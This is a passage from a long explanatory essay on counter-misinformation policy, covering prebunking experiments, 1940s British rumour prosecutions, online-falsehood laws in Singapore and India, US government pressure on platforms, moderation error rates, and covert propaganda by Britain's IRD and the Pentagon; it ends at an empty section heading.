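On social media, people see manipulative posts among jokes, football and news from friends, without a quiz telling them what to look for. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated feed to test whether people would apply the lesson without prompting. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through posts, watched either the emotional-language cartoon or an unrelated video, and then carried on scrolling. They could not skip either video.

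The cartoon reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts in only one experiment, by 0.16 standard deviations. In that experiment, every manipulative post used the technique in the cartoon. When the researchers added posts with other kinds of manipulation, the effect on sharing disappeared. The cartoon also had no effect on sharing in the two experiments that used real tweets, but those results are weaker evidence because many of the tweets were emotional without being manipulative. There is nothing wrong with sharing an honest tweet about a frightening event.

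Roozenbeek and colleagues tested the cartoon on the real Twitter, now X. They targeted 967,640 users who followed accounts with at least one tweet flagged as misinformation, using either the cartoon or a control video. The two groups then posted much the same things. In the first of two campaigns, about 0.47 per cent of each group's tweets with links pointed to unreliable sites.

This null result is weak evidence that the cartoon failed, because only about 7.5 per cent of the targeted users are likely to have seen a video, and Twitter's privacy rules prevented the researchers from knowing which users had. If the cartoon had cut its viewers' links to unreliable sites by a tenth, the average for the whole group would have fallen by only 0.75 per cent. The advertising was cheap, at about 11 cents a view.

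Adam Berinsky, who ran the "death panels" experiments, expects all such measures to have modest effects. In MIT News' *When rumors take flight* (2023), he says that one intervention can move people's views "a couple of percentage points", and several together perhaps five or six. He thinks it would help more if politicians stopped spreading falsehoods.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Lerner's charge of universal scepticism has returned in a form that researchers can test. Somebody who calls more false stories false may have become better at telling them apart from true ones, or may simply be calling everything false. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work with wartime radar operators, separates these possibilities. A common measure of discernment is

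d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of false items that a person calls false, and F is the share of true items that the person wrongly calls false. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so d′ rises only if the gap between the two converted values grows. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | False items called false (H) | True items called false (F) | d′ |
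|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| After training that only adds suspicion | 84% | 50% | 1.0 |
| After training that improves discernment | 77% | 23% | 1.5 |

Training that merely adds suspicion would do more harm than good in daily life, because most of what people read is not false. A researcher who looked only at the false items would miss this harm and prefer that training. If 5 of every 100 stories were false, the suspicious readers would catch, on average, less than one more false story and wrongly reject about 18 more true ones. The actual share of false stories may be lower still, given how few unreliable links the Twitter users posted.

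Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes the dispute over prebunking. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed eight prebunking studies and found that participants had become more suspicious of all news but no better at telling true from false. The next year a separate team collected its own data and reached a similar conclusion.

Supporters of inoculation answered with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. An earlier review of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, also found that inoculated people believed false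 items less and true items slightly more.

Stafford finds the 33-experiment analysis impressive but notes that all the data came from the supporters' own research group. If the group's experiments shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot, pooling them would not remove it. The reservation is fair, especially since Wang and colleagues found that an effect disappeared when they made the material less tidy.

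The European trial gives some support to both sides. Viewers did not rate honest posts as more manipulative than non-viewers did. But when asked to name the technique in a post, viewers were 0.09 to 0.24 standard deviations less likely to answer correctly that an honest post contained none. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar wrong answers on the list confused them. Another possibility is that people who have just learned about scapegoating start to see it everywhere, as Miller's "smarty" pupils did.

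Results also depend on the topic. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that a prebunk about accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements against climate action and did not meaningfully change how they judged true ones. Prebunking therefore risks creating general distrust but does not always do so. A bureau should test each lesson on both true and false items before releasing it, and drop any lesson that lowers belief in both.

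### Publishing intelligence before an invasion

The United States and Britain publicly warned about particular claims and plans before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Officials released intelligence they would normally have kept secret, partly so that people would recognize a staged excuse for war.

| Date | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | US intelligence, reported by the *Washington Post*, said Russia was planning an offensive early in 2022 with up to 175,000 troops | Russia invaded with a force of roughly that size |
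| 22 January 2022 | Britain said Moscow was considering Yevhen Murayev, a former Ukrainian MP, as head of a puppet government | Murayev denied it, and Russia never took Kyiv |
| 3 February | US officials said Russia was planning a film of a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners | No film matching the description became public |
| 17 February | The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the UN Security Council to expect an invented pretext, theatrical emergency meetings and then an attack that would include Kyiv | Events broadly followed this order |

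The warnings gave journalists a reason to look for fakes, although they might well have checked the material that followed anyway. On 18 February the leaders of two Russian-backed regions in eastern Ukraine released videos announcing an urgent evacuation, and reporters found from the files' metadata that the men had recorded them two days earlier. The investigative group Bellingcat then examined footage of a supposed Ukrainian roadside bombing. Experts it consulted said that cuts on a victim's skull looked like a pathologist's work, which suggested that someone had placed a corpse at the scene.

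Russia failed to persuade most governments that Ukraine had started the war. On 2 March the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed to this, because by then Russian tanks were visibly driving towards Kyiv. The warnings probably helped allies prepare sanctions before the invasion, even though French intelligence had doubted that Russia would attack.

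The warnings did not prevent the invasion, and there is little sign that they changed minds in Russia, where the state controlled television. In March the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that 81 per cent of respondents supported the army's actions, though some may have been afraid to say otherwise. The warnings also had a downside for Ukraine, the country they were meant to help. In late January President Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy.

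Officials asked the public to trust them without showing much proof. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence of the planned film, the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, replied that his statement was the declassified information. Many listeners remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Russia may have dropped the film because the United States exposed it, but the public can't tell a warning that succeeds this way from a false alarm. A government can issue such warnings without losing credibility only if enough of its others have visibly come true, as the main warning, that Russia would invade Ukraine, did three weeks later.

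### Prebunking AI-made material

Technique training has a clear advantage against generative AI because its usefulness doesn't depend on how many false items are produced. A reader who can recognize scapegoating can spot it in a thousand differently worded posts. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, using false claims written by GPT-4o. They first analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and sorted their persuasion strategies into 13 groups, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. Then they randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions.

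The full lesson described the strategies, gave people practice in spotting them, and reminded them that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. Participants then rated how believable they found seven true claims and 13 false ones, from 1 to 7. Compared with no lesson, the full lesson widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was too little to rule out chance. On topics people said they knew little about, the gap widened by 0.42 points, which was statistically significant. Belief in true claims stayed at about 5.1.

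The gain on unfamiliar topics is encouraging, since nobody has had time to check claims on such topics. But it was small, and Guo and colleagues did not test how long it lasted. When people explained their ratings of false claims, they named one of the strategies only 4.1 per cent of the time after the full lesson, compared with 1.3 per cent without a lesson.

Propagandists can study the same material. In a separate test with simulated readers, Guo and colleagues gave a language model their list of strategies, and the average believability of its false claims rose from 2.68 to 2.94 out of 7. Propagandists can also avoid the familiar tricks. In the British chatbot experiments, the models persuaded people best when they supplied many facts, some of them wrong. A calm list of statistics contains no scapegoat or alarming language. Card stacking is the only one of Miller's seven devices that comes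 close to describing it, and readers can't tell that facts are missing if they have never heard them.

Advice to look for visual flaws is worse, because it goes out of date. In 2018 the computer scientist Siwei Lyu and colleagues reported that people in fake videos hardly blinked, since the software had learned from photographs in which few people had their eyes closed. Forgers soon produced faces that blinked. Advice to count fingers has become outdated in the same way. Somebody who still relies on it may accept a fake because the hands look right, or reject a genuine photograph because motion has blurred the hands. It is safer to teach people to ask who first published a picture and whether an independent source has confirmed the event.

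AI can also help write prebunks. Mitchell Linegar and colleagues used a language model to help write warnings about election rumours, which they tested on 4,293 registered American voters in August 2024. The warnings reduced belief in the rumours for at least a week. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes software that sorts COVID-19 falsehoods by theme and drafts replies to them, but its developers had tested it only on stored data, not on people.

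Warning people about an obscure claim carries the same risk as rebutting one, so officials should not warn about every claim that might appear, even if faster drafting makes that tempting. Election officials can sensibly prebunk the story about vote-switching machines, because it comes back regularly and many voters will already know it. When a falsehood has only been predicted, they should have the answer ready and wait to see whether the story spreads.

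## Punishing rumour-spreaders and asking for posts to be removed

Prebunks and rebuttals leave a false story in circulation. Governments have also tried to stop people from repeating it, by taking them to court or, more recently, by having their posts labelled or removed. Britain began prosecuting rumour-spreaders in the summer of 1940, and within weeks Churchill ordered a review of the sentences. Most democracies now act against posts more often than against their authors. This penalty is milder, but officials and companies can impose it far more often and on far less evidence.

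### A clerk in court

In early June 1940, Sidney House became the first person prosecuted over a Haw-Haw rumour under the wartime rule against false statements. House, the Mansfield clerk who credited Lord Haw-Haw with gossip he had heard from passers-by, had taken the story to the police himself. As *Confronting Lord Haw–Haw* recounts, Cecil de Sausmarez of the Ministry of Information gave the court evidence from the BBC's transcripts and described the "enormous number" of such rumours reaching his office. The magistrates fined House £10, plus five guineas in costs, and gave him a month to pay. The Ministry then printed a leaflet about the case as a warning.

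The transcripts and House's confession made the case unusually easy to prove. But the Ministry was also asking the public to report rumours, and people could read in the leaflet what had happened to a man who reported one badly.

Later cases were weaker. Lancashire magistrates acquitted John and Sarah Riley, a couple from Bacup, but told everybody to take the case as a warning. In May 1942 a Bath court fined Frank Carle, a senior fire watcher, £5 for saying that Haw-Haw had threatened the city. Carle said he had only asked whether anyone else had heard the threat, and the court called him "more of a fool than a knave". The head of BBC Monitoring complained that the rumour was too vague to give proper evidence about.

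The rule used against House applied only to false statements. On 11 June 1940 the government added a regulation against statements likely to cause "alarm and despondency", which could also cover opinions. According to Hansard (1940), the home secretary, Sir John Anderson, assured MPs that nobody could bring a case without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, and that the courts would decide which statements qualified. One MP replied that many members had great difficulty understanding the phrase, and asked Anderson what he thought it meant. Anderson did not explain it, though he said that doing so would not be difficult.

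### The Silent Column

According to Fox's *Careless Talk*, the next step came from Churchill, who heard in June that rumours had badly damaged morale during the Dunkirk evacuation and ordered a stronger campaign against them. On 11 July the Minister of Information, Duff Cooper, broadcast an appeal to join a "Silent Column" of people who pledged not to gossip and to stop others from gossiping. The advertisements named types to watch for, including Mr Knowall, Miss Teacup Whisper and Mr Glumpot. They advised anyone who overheard careless talk to take out an old envelope and start writing it down.

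Earlier security posters had mostly warned people not to give away military secrets. The Silent Column also warned against gloomy talk and rumour, and it told readers to report to the police anyone who habitually spread worry. Time's *Great Britain to Preserve a Way of Life* reported quarter-page advertisements for the campaign in 108 newspapers and 72 magazines.

Courts were sentencing people in the same weeks. Time reported that 17 people received a total of 123 weeks in prison and £162 in fines in a single week. Harry Blessingdon, a young engineer, got three months and a £60 fine for telling a clergyman in a hotel lobby about an airport he had built. William Garbett, a Birmingham clerk, got a year for remarking over lunch that it would be a good job when the British Empire was finished. A spy in the lobby might have learned something from Blessingdon, but Garbett had expressed an opinion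 that contained no factual claim to check.

### What the public noticed

Home Intelligence, the Ministry's own service for monitoring public opinion, reported almost at once that the prosecutions were doing damage. The Ministry of Information's *Daily Report on Morale* (1940) for 17 July describes sympathy for a "poor old man of 74" prosecuted for saying he thought Hitler would win. Many Londoners believed the prosecutions caused more dismay than the talk did. Three days later the Ministry called the prosecutions the most serious cause of tension in the country, and quoted one person as saying, "It's the Gestapo over here".

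People also resented the double standard between newspapers and private citizens. Popular newspapers had announced that Hitler would invade on Friday 19 July, which led some readers to change their domestic and business plans. Residents in the south-east pointed out that a private citizen could go to prison for saying the same thing.

Cooper's advertising and the prosecutions were separate operations, but they looked like one. On 22 July the Ministry of Information reported that the public considered the relationship between them "sinister". The advertisements may have reached few people. Investigators found that less than 10 per cent of employees in one large aircraft factory, and under 5 per cent of people in a sample village, had heard of the Silent Column. The Ministry reported these results internally on 26 July and added that the prosecutions were a general topic of conversation.

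One factory and one village do not represent a whole country, and the regional offices had been sending in complaints about the campaign from many places. Still, the contrast is believable, because people repeat a story about a neighbour or a pensioner in court without prompting, much as they repeat a rumour, while an advertisement has to compete with every other official instruction. Most people seem to have learned about the government's policy on rumour from its punishments.

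The policy may have reduced careless talk. Officials in Leeds called the anti-rumour campaign successful, those in Newcastle reported that rumours had "largely diminished", and those in Cambridge thought the Silent Column had checked irresponsible talk. These were impressions, and people may have either stopped passing on rumours or become more careful about who was listening. At a factory in Mitcham, workers were speaking less freely than usual and took great care whenever anyone mentioned the war. The government relied on overheard conversation to learn what people believed, and its policy had made that conversation less candid.

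### Twelve days later

Churchill dropped the Silent Column on 23 July, 12 days after Cooper's broadcast. He told MPs that it had been well meant but looked less attractive "down in black and white", because it seemed to rule out reasonable discussion of the war. According to Hansard, he had also asked Anderson to review every sentence passed for loose or defeatist talk, and to reduce or cancel it unless the person had meant harm. He said the government had no wish "to make crimes out of silly vapourings", but he refused to withdraw or amend the regulation when asked.

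Hansard's *Restrictive Regulations* records Anderson telling MPs that the review covered 74 cases under the June regulation. According to the MP Sir John Mellor, Anderson had reduced or cancelled the penalties of 13 people by 8 August, and Hansard shows that Anderson did not dispute the number. If all 13 were among the 74, that is about 18 per cent. He overturned no convictions and said that no question of wrongful conviction had arisen. The review therefore corrected harsh penalties but did not address whether the regulation had criminalised people who were merely pessimistic.

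Lord Snell, speaking for the government on 1 August, conceded that the slogan "certainly did not have the desired effect", according to Hansard. He could not say how much it had cost. The Ministry went back to a milder slogan about keeping the enemy in the dark and reissued the cartoonist Fougasse's comic posters. Fox argues that the episode eventually helped morale because people defined what they were fighting for by objecting to it, though if so, the credit belongs to the objectors.

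Britain still prosecutes people for false statements, under a narrower law. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send, without a reasonable excuse, a message the sender knows to be false and intends to cause real psychological or physical harm. In August 2024 a court jailed Dimitrie Stoica for three months over a TikTok livestream in which he pretended a far-right mob was chasing him through Derby. Stoica, like House, had made a claim about events that police could check. Garbett's lunchtime remark would not be an offence under this law.

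### Correction orders in Singapore

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, which took effect in October 2019, lets ministers act against false statements online. A minister who decides that a statement of fact is false, and that acting against it is in the public interest, can order the author to attach a notice saying so, with a link to the government's account. The original post stays up. Ministers can also order the post to be removed, or make a platform display the notice if the author refuses. An individual who disobeys risks up to a year in prison and a fine of S$20,000.

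A correction order, like a reply underneath the original post, mostly reaches people who are already reading the claim. Unlike removal, it also lets them compare the claim with the correction.

The weakness is that ministers judge statements about their own work. The first order, in November 2019, went to Brad Bowyer, an opposition party member, over a post about the government's influence on state investment funds. During election campaigns, senior civil servants use the power instead. This puts some distance between the order and the candidates, but the officials still work for the same government.

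Anyone who receives an order must first ask the minister to change or cancel it, and can then appeal to the High Court. The court can set the order aside if the statement is true, if it is not a statement of fact, or if the person never made it. The notice normally stays up in the meantime. In December 2019 the manpower minister issued orders against the opposition Singapore Democratic Party over posts about employment. In October 2021 the Court of Appeal largely upheld the orders but set aside part of one. The ruling came 22 months after the orders were issued, and Singapore had held a general election in between.

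### India's fact-check unit

India tried to put pressure on platforms with rules issued in April 2023, which let the central government appoint a unit to identify "fake or false or misleading" information about the government's own business. A platform that left such material up risked losing its legal protection from liability for users' posts. The government argued that platforms could add a disclaimer instead of deleting anything, and that the courts would have the final say. But a platform has an obvious reason to delete a user's post rather than risk a lawsuit over it.

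The comedian Kunal Kamra, along with press and broadcasting associations, challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. Kamra argued that under the rule no one could safely publish satire about the government. In January 2024 the two judges disagreed. Justice Gautam Patel held that the rule made the government the judge of claims about itself, while Justice Neela Gokhale would have upheld it. In March the government appointed the fact-checking unit of its Press Information Bureau to judge claims about it, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment the next day.

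A third judge, Atul Chandurkar, sided with Patel in September 2024, and the High Court struck the rule down. He found that "fake, false or misleading" was too vague, that the rule restricted speech more than India's constitution allows, and that it would frighten platforms and users into silence. The rule gave the author of a post no right to a hearing before the unit decided.

The unit had been publishing fact-checks since 2019 without this power, so its mistakes were public. In December 2020 it labelled a genuine recruitment notice from the Intelligence Bureau as fake. The unit, itself a government office, should have been able to check the notice with a telephone call. Disputes about unemployment figures or pandemic deaths are much harder to settle.

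### Requests from British officials

British officials used no legal power to get posts removed during the pandemic. The Counter Disinformation Unit, then part of the department for culture and media, looked for false claims about COVID-19 and flagged some of them to platforms, which decided whether the posts broke their terms of service. The government said any user could do the same with the "report" button, but few users have direct contact with the companies or help write the laws that regulate them.

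The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained some of the records and published them in January 2023. They show that the unit and similar teams had logged criticism of government policy from politicians, academics and journalists, including the Conservative MP David Davis. Some of this criticism was plainly opinion. The records do not establish that officials asked platforms to remove those comments. The government said it did not refer posts by politicians or journalists.

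Outsiders could not easily check that, because the unit published no list of its requests. Someone whose post disappeared could appeal to the platform, but usually would not have known that an official was involved, whereas House knew who had accused him and what the evidence was.

### Murthy v. Missouri

In the United States, two states and five social media users sued over similar requests. They said the White House, health officials, the FBI and other agencies had pushed platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. These officials had no power to order a removal, but some of their emails were angry, and the administration had talked publicly about changing the law that protects platforms from lawsuits. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana banned many of these contacts, and an appeals court approved a narrower ban.

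On 26 June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court lifted the ban by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because they had not shown that a particular official had caused a platform to restrict their posts and was likely to do so again. The platforms had their own policies and had often started enforcing them before officials contacted them. The Court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that one plaintiff, the health activist Jill Hines, had shown enough to sue, and that the White House had probably coerced Facebook.

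The legal line is fairly clear. A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, all nine justices had agreed that officials may persuade a private company but may not coerce it into punishing speech they dislike. But it is hard to prove whether officials persuaded or coerced a company when the emails are private and the company makes the final decision.

Both sides made mistakes. From February to May 2021 Facebook removed claims that the virus was man-made, then allowed them again because scientists and governments were treating the question as open. In an internal email later published by a congressional committee, a Facebook executive explained that the company had removed the claims under pressure from the administration and others, and should not have done so. The case against the officials also contained errors. The Louisiana judge wrote that Twitter had set up a streamlined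 process for "censorship requests". Barrett pointed out that the evidence concerned a portal Twitter had mentioned after the White House asked it to remove an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter.

The lawsuit also affected useful work. Meta said in late 2023 that the US government had stopped sharing information with it about foreign election interference that July, the month of the first ban. Hardly anyone had complained about these warnings, which concerned who ran an account.

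In January 2025 President Trump signed an order forbidding federal officials to interfere unconstitutionally with Americans' speech, but officials continued to contact platforms. In October 2025 his attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced that Facebook had removed a group page about immigration agents in Chicago after the Justice Department contacted the company. Bondi said people had used the page to target the agents, while critics said that sharing sightings of public officials is lawful. Both administrations believed they were preventing harm, and no court reviewed the posts first in either case.

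The informal methods are the hardest to challenge. Each of Singapore's orders names a statement and a minister, so a court could find an error in an order, but an author whose post is merely flagged to a platform has nothing to appeal against. A government that wants to flag posts could fix much of this by publishing each request, telling the author, and recording what the platform did. It could delay publication when a police investigation requires it.

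### When removal has a good case

Rebuttals take time, and some false claims do their damage within hours. After a teenager killed three girls in Southport, England, on 29 July 2024, posts on X gave the attacker an invented Muslim name and said he had arrived by boat. The police said the next day that the name was wrong. That evening a crowd attacked the town's mosque and injured more than 50 police officers. Slowing the spread of the invented name on the first afternoon would not have silenced any legitimate opinion.

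Removing the posts might not have prevented the riot. The suspect was 17, so the police were not naming him, and people speculated about who he was. The violence also continued after a judge released his real name on 1 August. Removal works better when officials can publish the missing fact at the same time.

Direct calls for violence differ from rumours because a court can judge them without deciding whether a factual claim is true. For example, "Burn down the mosque tonight" is incitement whatever the speaker believes about the attacker.

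False voting instructions are also suited to removal. Before the 2016 American election, Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. The published voting rules showed that they could not. Prosecutors counted at least 4,900 telephone numbers that had sent the text, though some senders may have been curious or joking. A jury convicted Mackey in 2023, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. Taking down the images would have protected voters immediately, without anyone having to prove a conspiracy.

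Election officials have a strong case for asking a platform to remove a post that gives a false polling date. It is much harder to justify asking for the removal of a claim that the election was unfair, because that claim mixes fact with judgement and may concern the officials' own conduct.

### A small error rate and a great many posts

In 1940 each prosecution needed a witness, a lawyer's consent and a magistrate, which is one reason Anderson had only 74 cases to review. Software can now check every post on a platform for almost nothing. But false and harmful posts are rare, so even an accurate detector checks mostly lawful posts and risks flagging many of them by mistake.

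In an example with invented figures, a platform carries 100 million posts a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is false and harmful enough to remove. Its detector catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Posts a day | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| False and harmful | 100,000 | 95,000 |
| Lawful | 99,900,000 | 999,000 |

The platform removes 1,094,000 posts, and only 8.7 per cent of them deserved it. In general, if p is the share of posts that are harmful, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of lawful posts that it wrongly flags, then

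correct removals ÷ all removals = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

For half the removals to be correct, f would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.095 per cent. Even at 0.01 per cent, the platform would remove nearly 10,000 lawful posts a day. Human review would not easily solve the problem either, because checking the 1,094,000 removals at three minutes each would take about 6,800 people working eight-hour days.

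Actual platforms do better than this, partly because much of what they remove is spam, which is easier to recognize than a political falsehood. Meta said in January 2025 that it had been removing millions of items a day and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. At that rate, it would have made hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day, though it had a reason to stress its errors because it was announcing looser rules at the time.

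Generative AI makes the trade-off worse. Platforms can find exact copies of a picture or video by comparing digital fingerprints, so a person needs to judge the item only once. That doesn't work for text that a language model keeps rewording, so the platform needs a detector that recognizes the claim itself. Such a detector will also tend to flag posts that quote the claim to refute it, mock it or ask whether it is true, and a rumour column like the *Boston Herald*'s would be among the most likely to be flagged.

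Tight deadlines push companies the same way. In February 2026, India cut the deadline for platforms to obey official removal orders from 36 hours to three. A short deadline makes sense for a post containing a false evacuation order, but applying one to every post leaves little time for a person to read the post and ask whether the removal order is mistaken.

Singapore has tried a narrower rule for AI fakes. A law passed in October 2024 bans realistic, digitally made or altered material during an election if it shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. Candidates can ask officials to act, but they must declare that the material is false, and they risk a fine or the loss of their seat if they lie. Officials therefore hear from someone who knows the facts and has a reason to tell the truth. The law does not cover other kinds of fakes, such as an invented riot or a forged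 letter from a ministry.

Automated removal is safest for exact copies of material that a person has already examined. For reworded claims, a detector can send posts to a reviewer or add a link to the facts, so that a mistake results in an unwanted label instead of a removed post. Wrongful removal hardly affects a propagandist running AI agents, because the agents can post again from another account. But someone with only one account who is trying to warn neighbours about smoke from a chemical works may be unable to post the warning again.

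## Secrecy, political control and why bureaus were closed

Churchill dropped the Silent Column after 12 days because the public could see it and complain. Hardly anybody could complain about Britain's Information Research Department (IRD), because the Foreign Office kept it secret. Over its 29 years, its staff went from answering Soviet propaganda to forging documents and helping to discredit British citizens. American bureaus worked more openly, and politicians who suspected them of serving the other party took away their money or their legal authority.

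### From Soviet propaganda to forgery

Clement Attlee's Labour government set up the IRD in early 1948 to counter Soviet propaganda. Its money came from the Secret Vote, a fund for intelligence work that Parliament did not scrutinize. Staff wrote reports on subjects such as Soviet labour camps and gave them to journalists, trade unionists and friendly governments, who could use the material but not say where they got it. Neal Ascherson, who received the material as a young *Observer* reporter, says in the BBC's *'Fake news' sent out by government department* that it was "stale, out of date" and that he never relied on it.

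The department also took on work that had little to do with Soviet lies. After the Suez crisis of 1956 it worked against Arab nationalism, and in the 1960s against President Sukarno of Indonesia. According to The Conversation, it later supported Britain's entry into the European Economic Community by placing a letter or article a day in the quality press.

The department had 52 staff in 1949 and grew as its remit widened. *Techniques of Covert Propaganda*, by the historian Rory Cormac, cites the department's own files, which show 227 staff in 1960 and a peak of 362 in 1965. The Conversation gives 390 for 1965, and the journalist Paul Lashmar told the BBC that the department employed between 400 and 600 people in the early 1960s. The higher figures may include people the department's tables left out.

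Cormac also reproduces a top secret brief that British officials wrote for talks with the Americans in June 1960. The officials sorted covert propaganda by how easy it was to trace. "Grey" material was unattributable: a real newspaper printed it without naming the government that supplied it. "Black" material, such as a forged letter, was supposed to contain no sign of Western involvement. Between the two were "disavowable" operations, which Britain could deny, though with some embarrassment. The officials offered to lead on black propaganda and suggested that the Americans lead on grey.

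The brief tells officials making a forgery to choose a narrow target, such as one organization, and to check that their intelligence about it is completely accurate. They then had to match the paper, printing and style of a genuine document, which could take months, and post the forgery from a plausible place. British missions abroad had standing instructions to collect letterheads and signatures. The Active Measures Working Group later asked whether a forgery was well made enough to be Soviet, a test that British forgeries would also have passed.

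The officials listed five such operations since 1955, and admitted that once a forgery was in the post its effects were "largely unpredictable". They still thought forgeries worthwhile because even a failed one would make communists waste time looking for the culprit, a standard by which almost any forgery would count as a success.

A 1963 forgery shows that these operations could also hurt people they were not aimed at. Scores of African students had left Bulgaria complaining of racism, and the IRD wanted to increase the anger. It sent hundreds of newspapers and prominent people a statement on fake notepaper of the World Federation of Democratic Youth, a communist-backed body in Budapest. The statement described Africans as "emerging from the jungle darkness of want". A news agency in Zanzibar printed it in full, and the Nigerian student union called it a declaration of "white superiority".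 British officials had responded to the students' real complaint against Bulgaria by writing and circulating new racist abuse.

### Targets at home

In June 1951 a secret committee of officials recommended adding a Home Desk to the IRD to deal with communism in Britain. According to Declassified UK, which has examined the released files, the desk collected information from newspapers, books and the security service, MI5, and passed it to trusted contacts in the press, Parliament and universities. The group that discussed its operations met 104 times between 1952 and 1963. Each time new minutes arrived, members had to destroy the previous set.

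The strongest example in the desk's favor is its work against the communist leaders of the Electrical Trades Union, who faced accusations of rigging the union's 1959 election. An IRD file from 1961 calls the charge of conspiracy "itself a product of our action". The charge was true, and the High Court upheld it that year. But the union's members didn't know that the government had taken a side while they were deciding who should run their union.

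Other targets had less to do with any conspiracy. In 1962 Gerry Reynolds, the Labour MP for Islington North, asked for information on left-wing members of his local party. The IRD consulted MI5 and learned, among other things, that one of them had endorsed a Communist council candidate in 1951. An IRD officer thought the information "a bit stingy" but sent it to Reynolds.

In 1973 the head of the IRD offered Lord Chalfont, a journalist and former minister, a mostly finished article for *The Times* attacking the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm. Chalfont only needed to put his name to it. He showed interest but then backed out. In 1976 officials planned a "hatchet job" on *World in Action*, a television programme whose reporters were investigating child labour in Hong Kong, then a British colony. The department's head shelved the plan, mainly for fear that it would give the programme publicity.

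The desk's activity depended heavily on who was prime minister. Harold Wilson distrusted it, and by 1970 it was doing little more than answering requests from old contacts. Edward Heath revived it after he won that year's election. No committee of MPs could question either prime minister about his treatment of the desk.

### Closed from the inside

By 1972 the IRD had shrunk to just over 100 people, although an internal review the year before had found it was still needed. In 1976 one Foreign Office official wrote that its work could do "more harm than good" and was "practically impossible to evaluate in cost effectiveness". David Owen, the Labour foreign secretary, closed it in 1977. Cormac reports that Owen did so partly because he thought such covert work should not go on in a "grey zone" outside MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

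The public learned about the IRD only in January 1978, when David Leigh described it in *The Guardian*, so public anger played no part in its closure. After the closure, a new Overseas Information Department continued to write attributable and unattributable guidance for journalists and politicians, and Declassified UK says that a covert Special Production Unit continued activity like the IRD's.

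Secrecy therefore protected the department from scandal while it existed but left later governments to deal with the consequences. Britain has released almost 2,000 of the department's files since the start of 2019, and anyone who wants to dismiss a British denial as propaganda can now quote what British officials wrote in them about how to fake a letter.

### The Pentagon and the Chinese vaccine

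In June 2024 Reuters reported that the US military had run a secret campaign against China's Sinovac COVID-19 vaccine. It began in 2020 under President Trump and continued until mid-2021 under President Biden. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former military officials. Many posed as Filipinos and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". Accounts aimed at Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East suggested that the vaccine contained pork gelatine and that Islam forbade it.

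Officials saw the posts as counter-propaganda, a way to retaliate against Chinese diplomats who had been suggesting that American soldiers brought the virus to Wuhan. But the posts discouraged people from taking the first vaccine to reach the Philippines, before American ones were available there, and did not address the Chinese claim. According to Reuters, at least six senior American diplomats in the region had objected, but a 2019 order let military commanders go ahead without the State Department's agreement.

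Nobody has shown how many people refused a vaccine because of the campaign. By June 2021 the Philippines had fully vaccinated only 2.1 million of its 114 million people, but supplies were short, and a scandal over a dengue vaccine had already damaged trust. In 2022 Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory studied a different set of covert pro-Western accounts and found that most of their posts drew only a handful of likes or shares, and the vaccine accounts' posts may have drawn no more.

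Facebook's managers warned the Pentagon in 2020 that they could easily spot its fake accounts. The Pentagon later admitted to the Philippine government that it had questioned the safety of Sinovac's vaccine and had made "missteps". An American health official who denies a vaccine rumour in Manila now has to deal with that admission too.

### Congress and the Office of War Information

The Office of War Information identified itself openly to Americans, but this did not protect it from Congress. On 18 June 1943 the House of Representatives voted 218 to 114 to end funding for its domestic branch. The Senate saved the branch but left it only $2.75 million, too little for most of its work, and Congress barred it from producing pamphlets for the American public.

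Republicans said that the office was campaigning for Roosevelt's re-election. Their favourite evidence was *Victory*, a glossy magazine that had run a flattering article about the president. The office made it for readers abroad, but members of Congress could see it and expected that voters would too. Southern Democrats objected to *Negroes and the War*, a pamphlet on Black Americans' contribution, because they thought it promoted racial equality. The two complaints deserve different treatment, because an office that reports to a president who may stand again should expect questions about a flattering portrait of him, whereas the southern Democrats were protecting segregation.

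A group of the office's own writers had also resigned that April, complaining that men from advertising had taken over and preferred selling the war to explaining it. Congress evidently objected much less to propaganda aimed at foreign audiences, who could not vote, and the overseas branch escaped the worst of the cuts and continued until 1945.

### Three weeks in 2022

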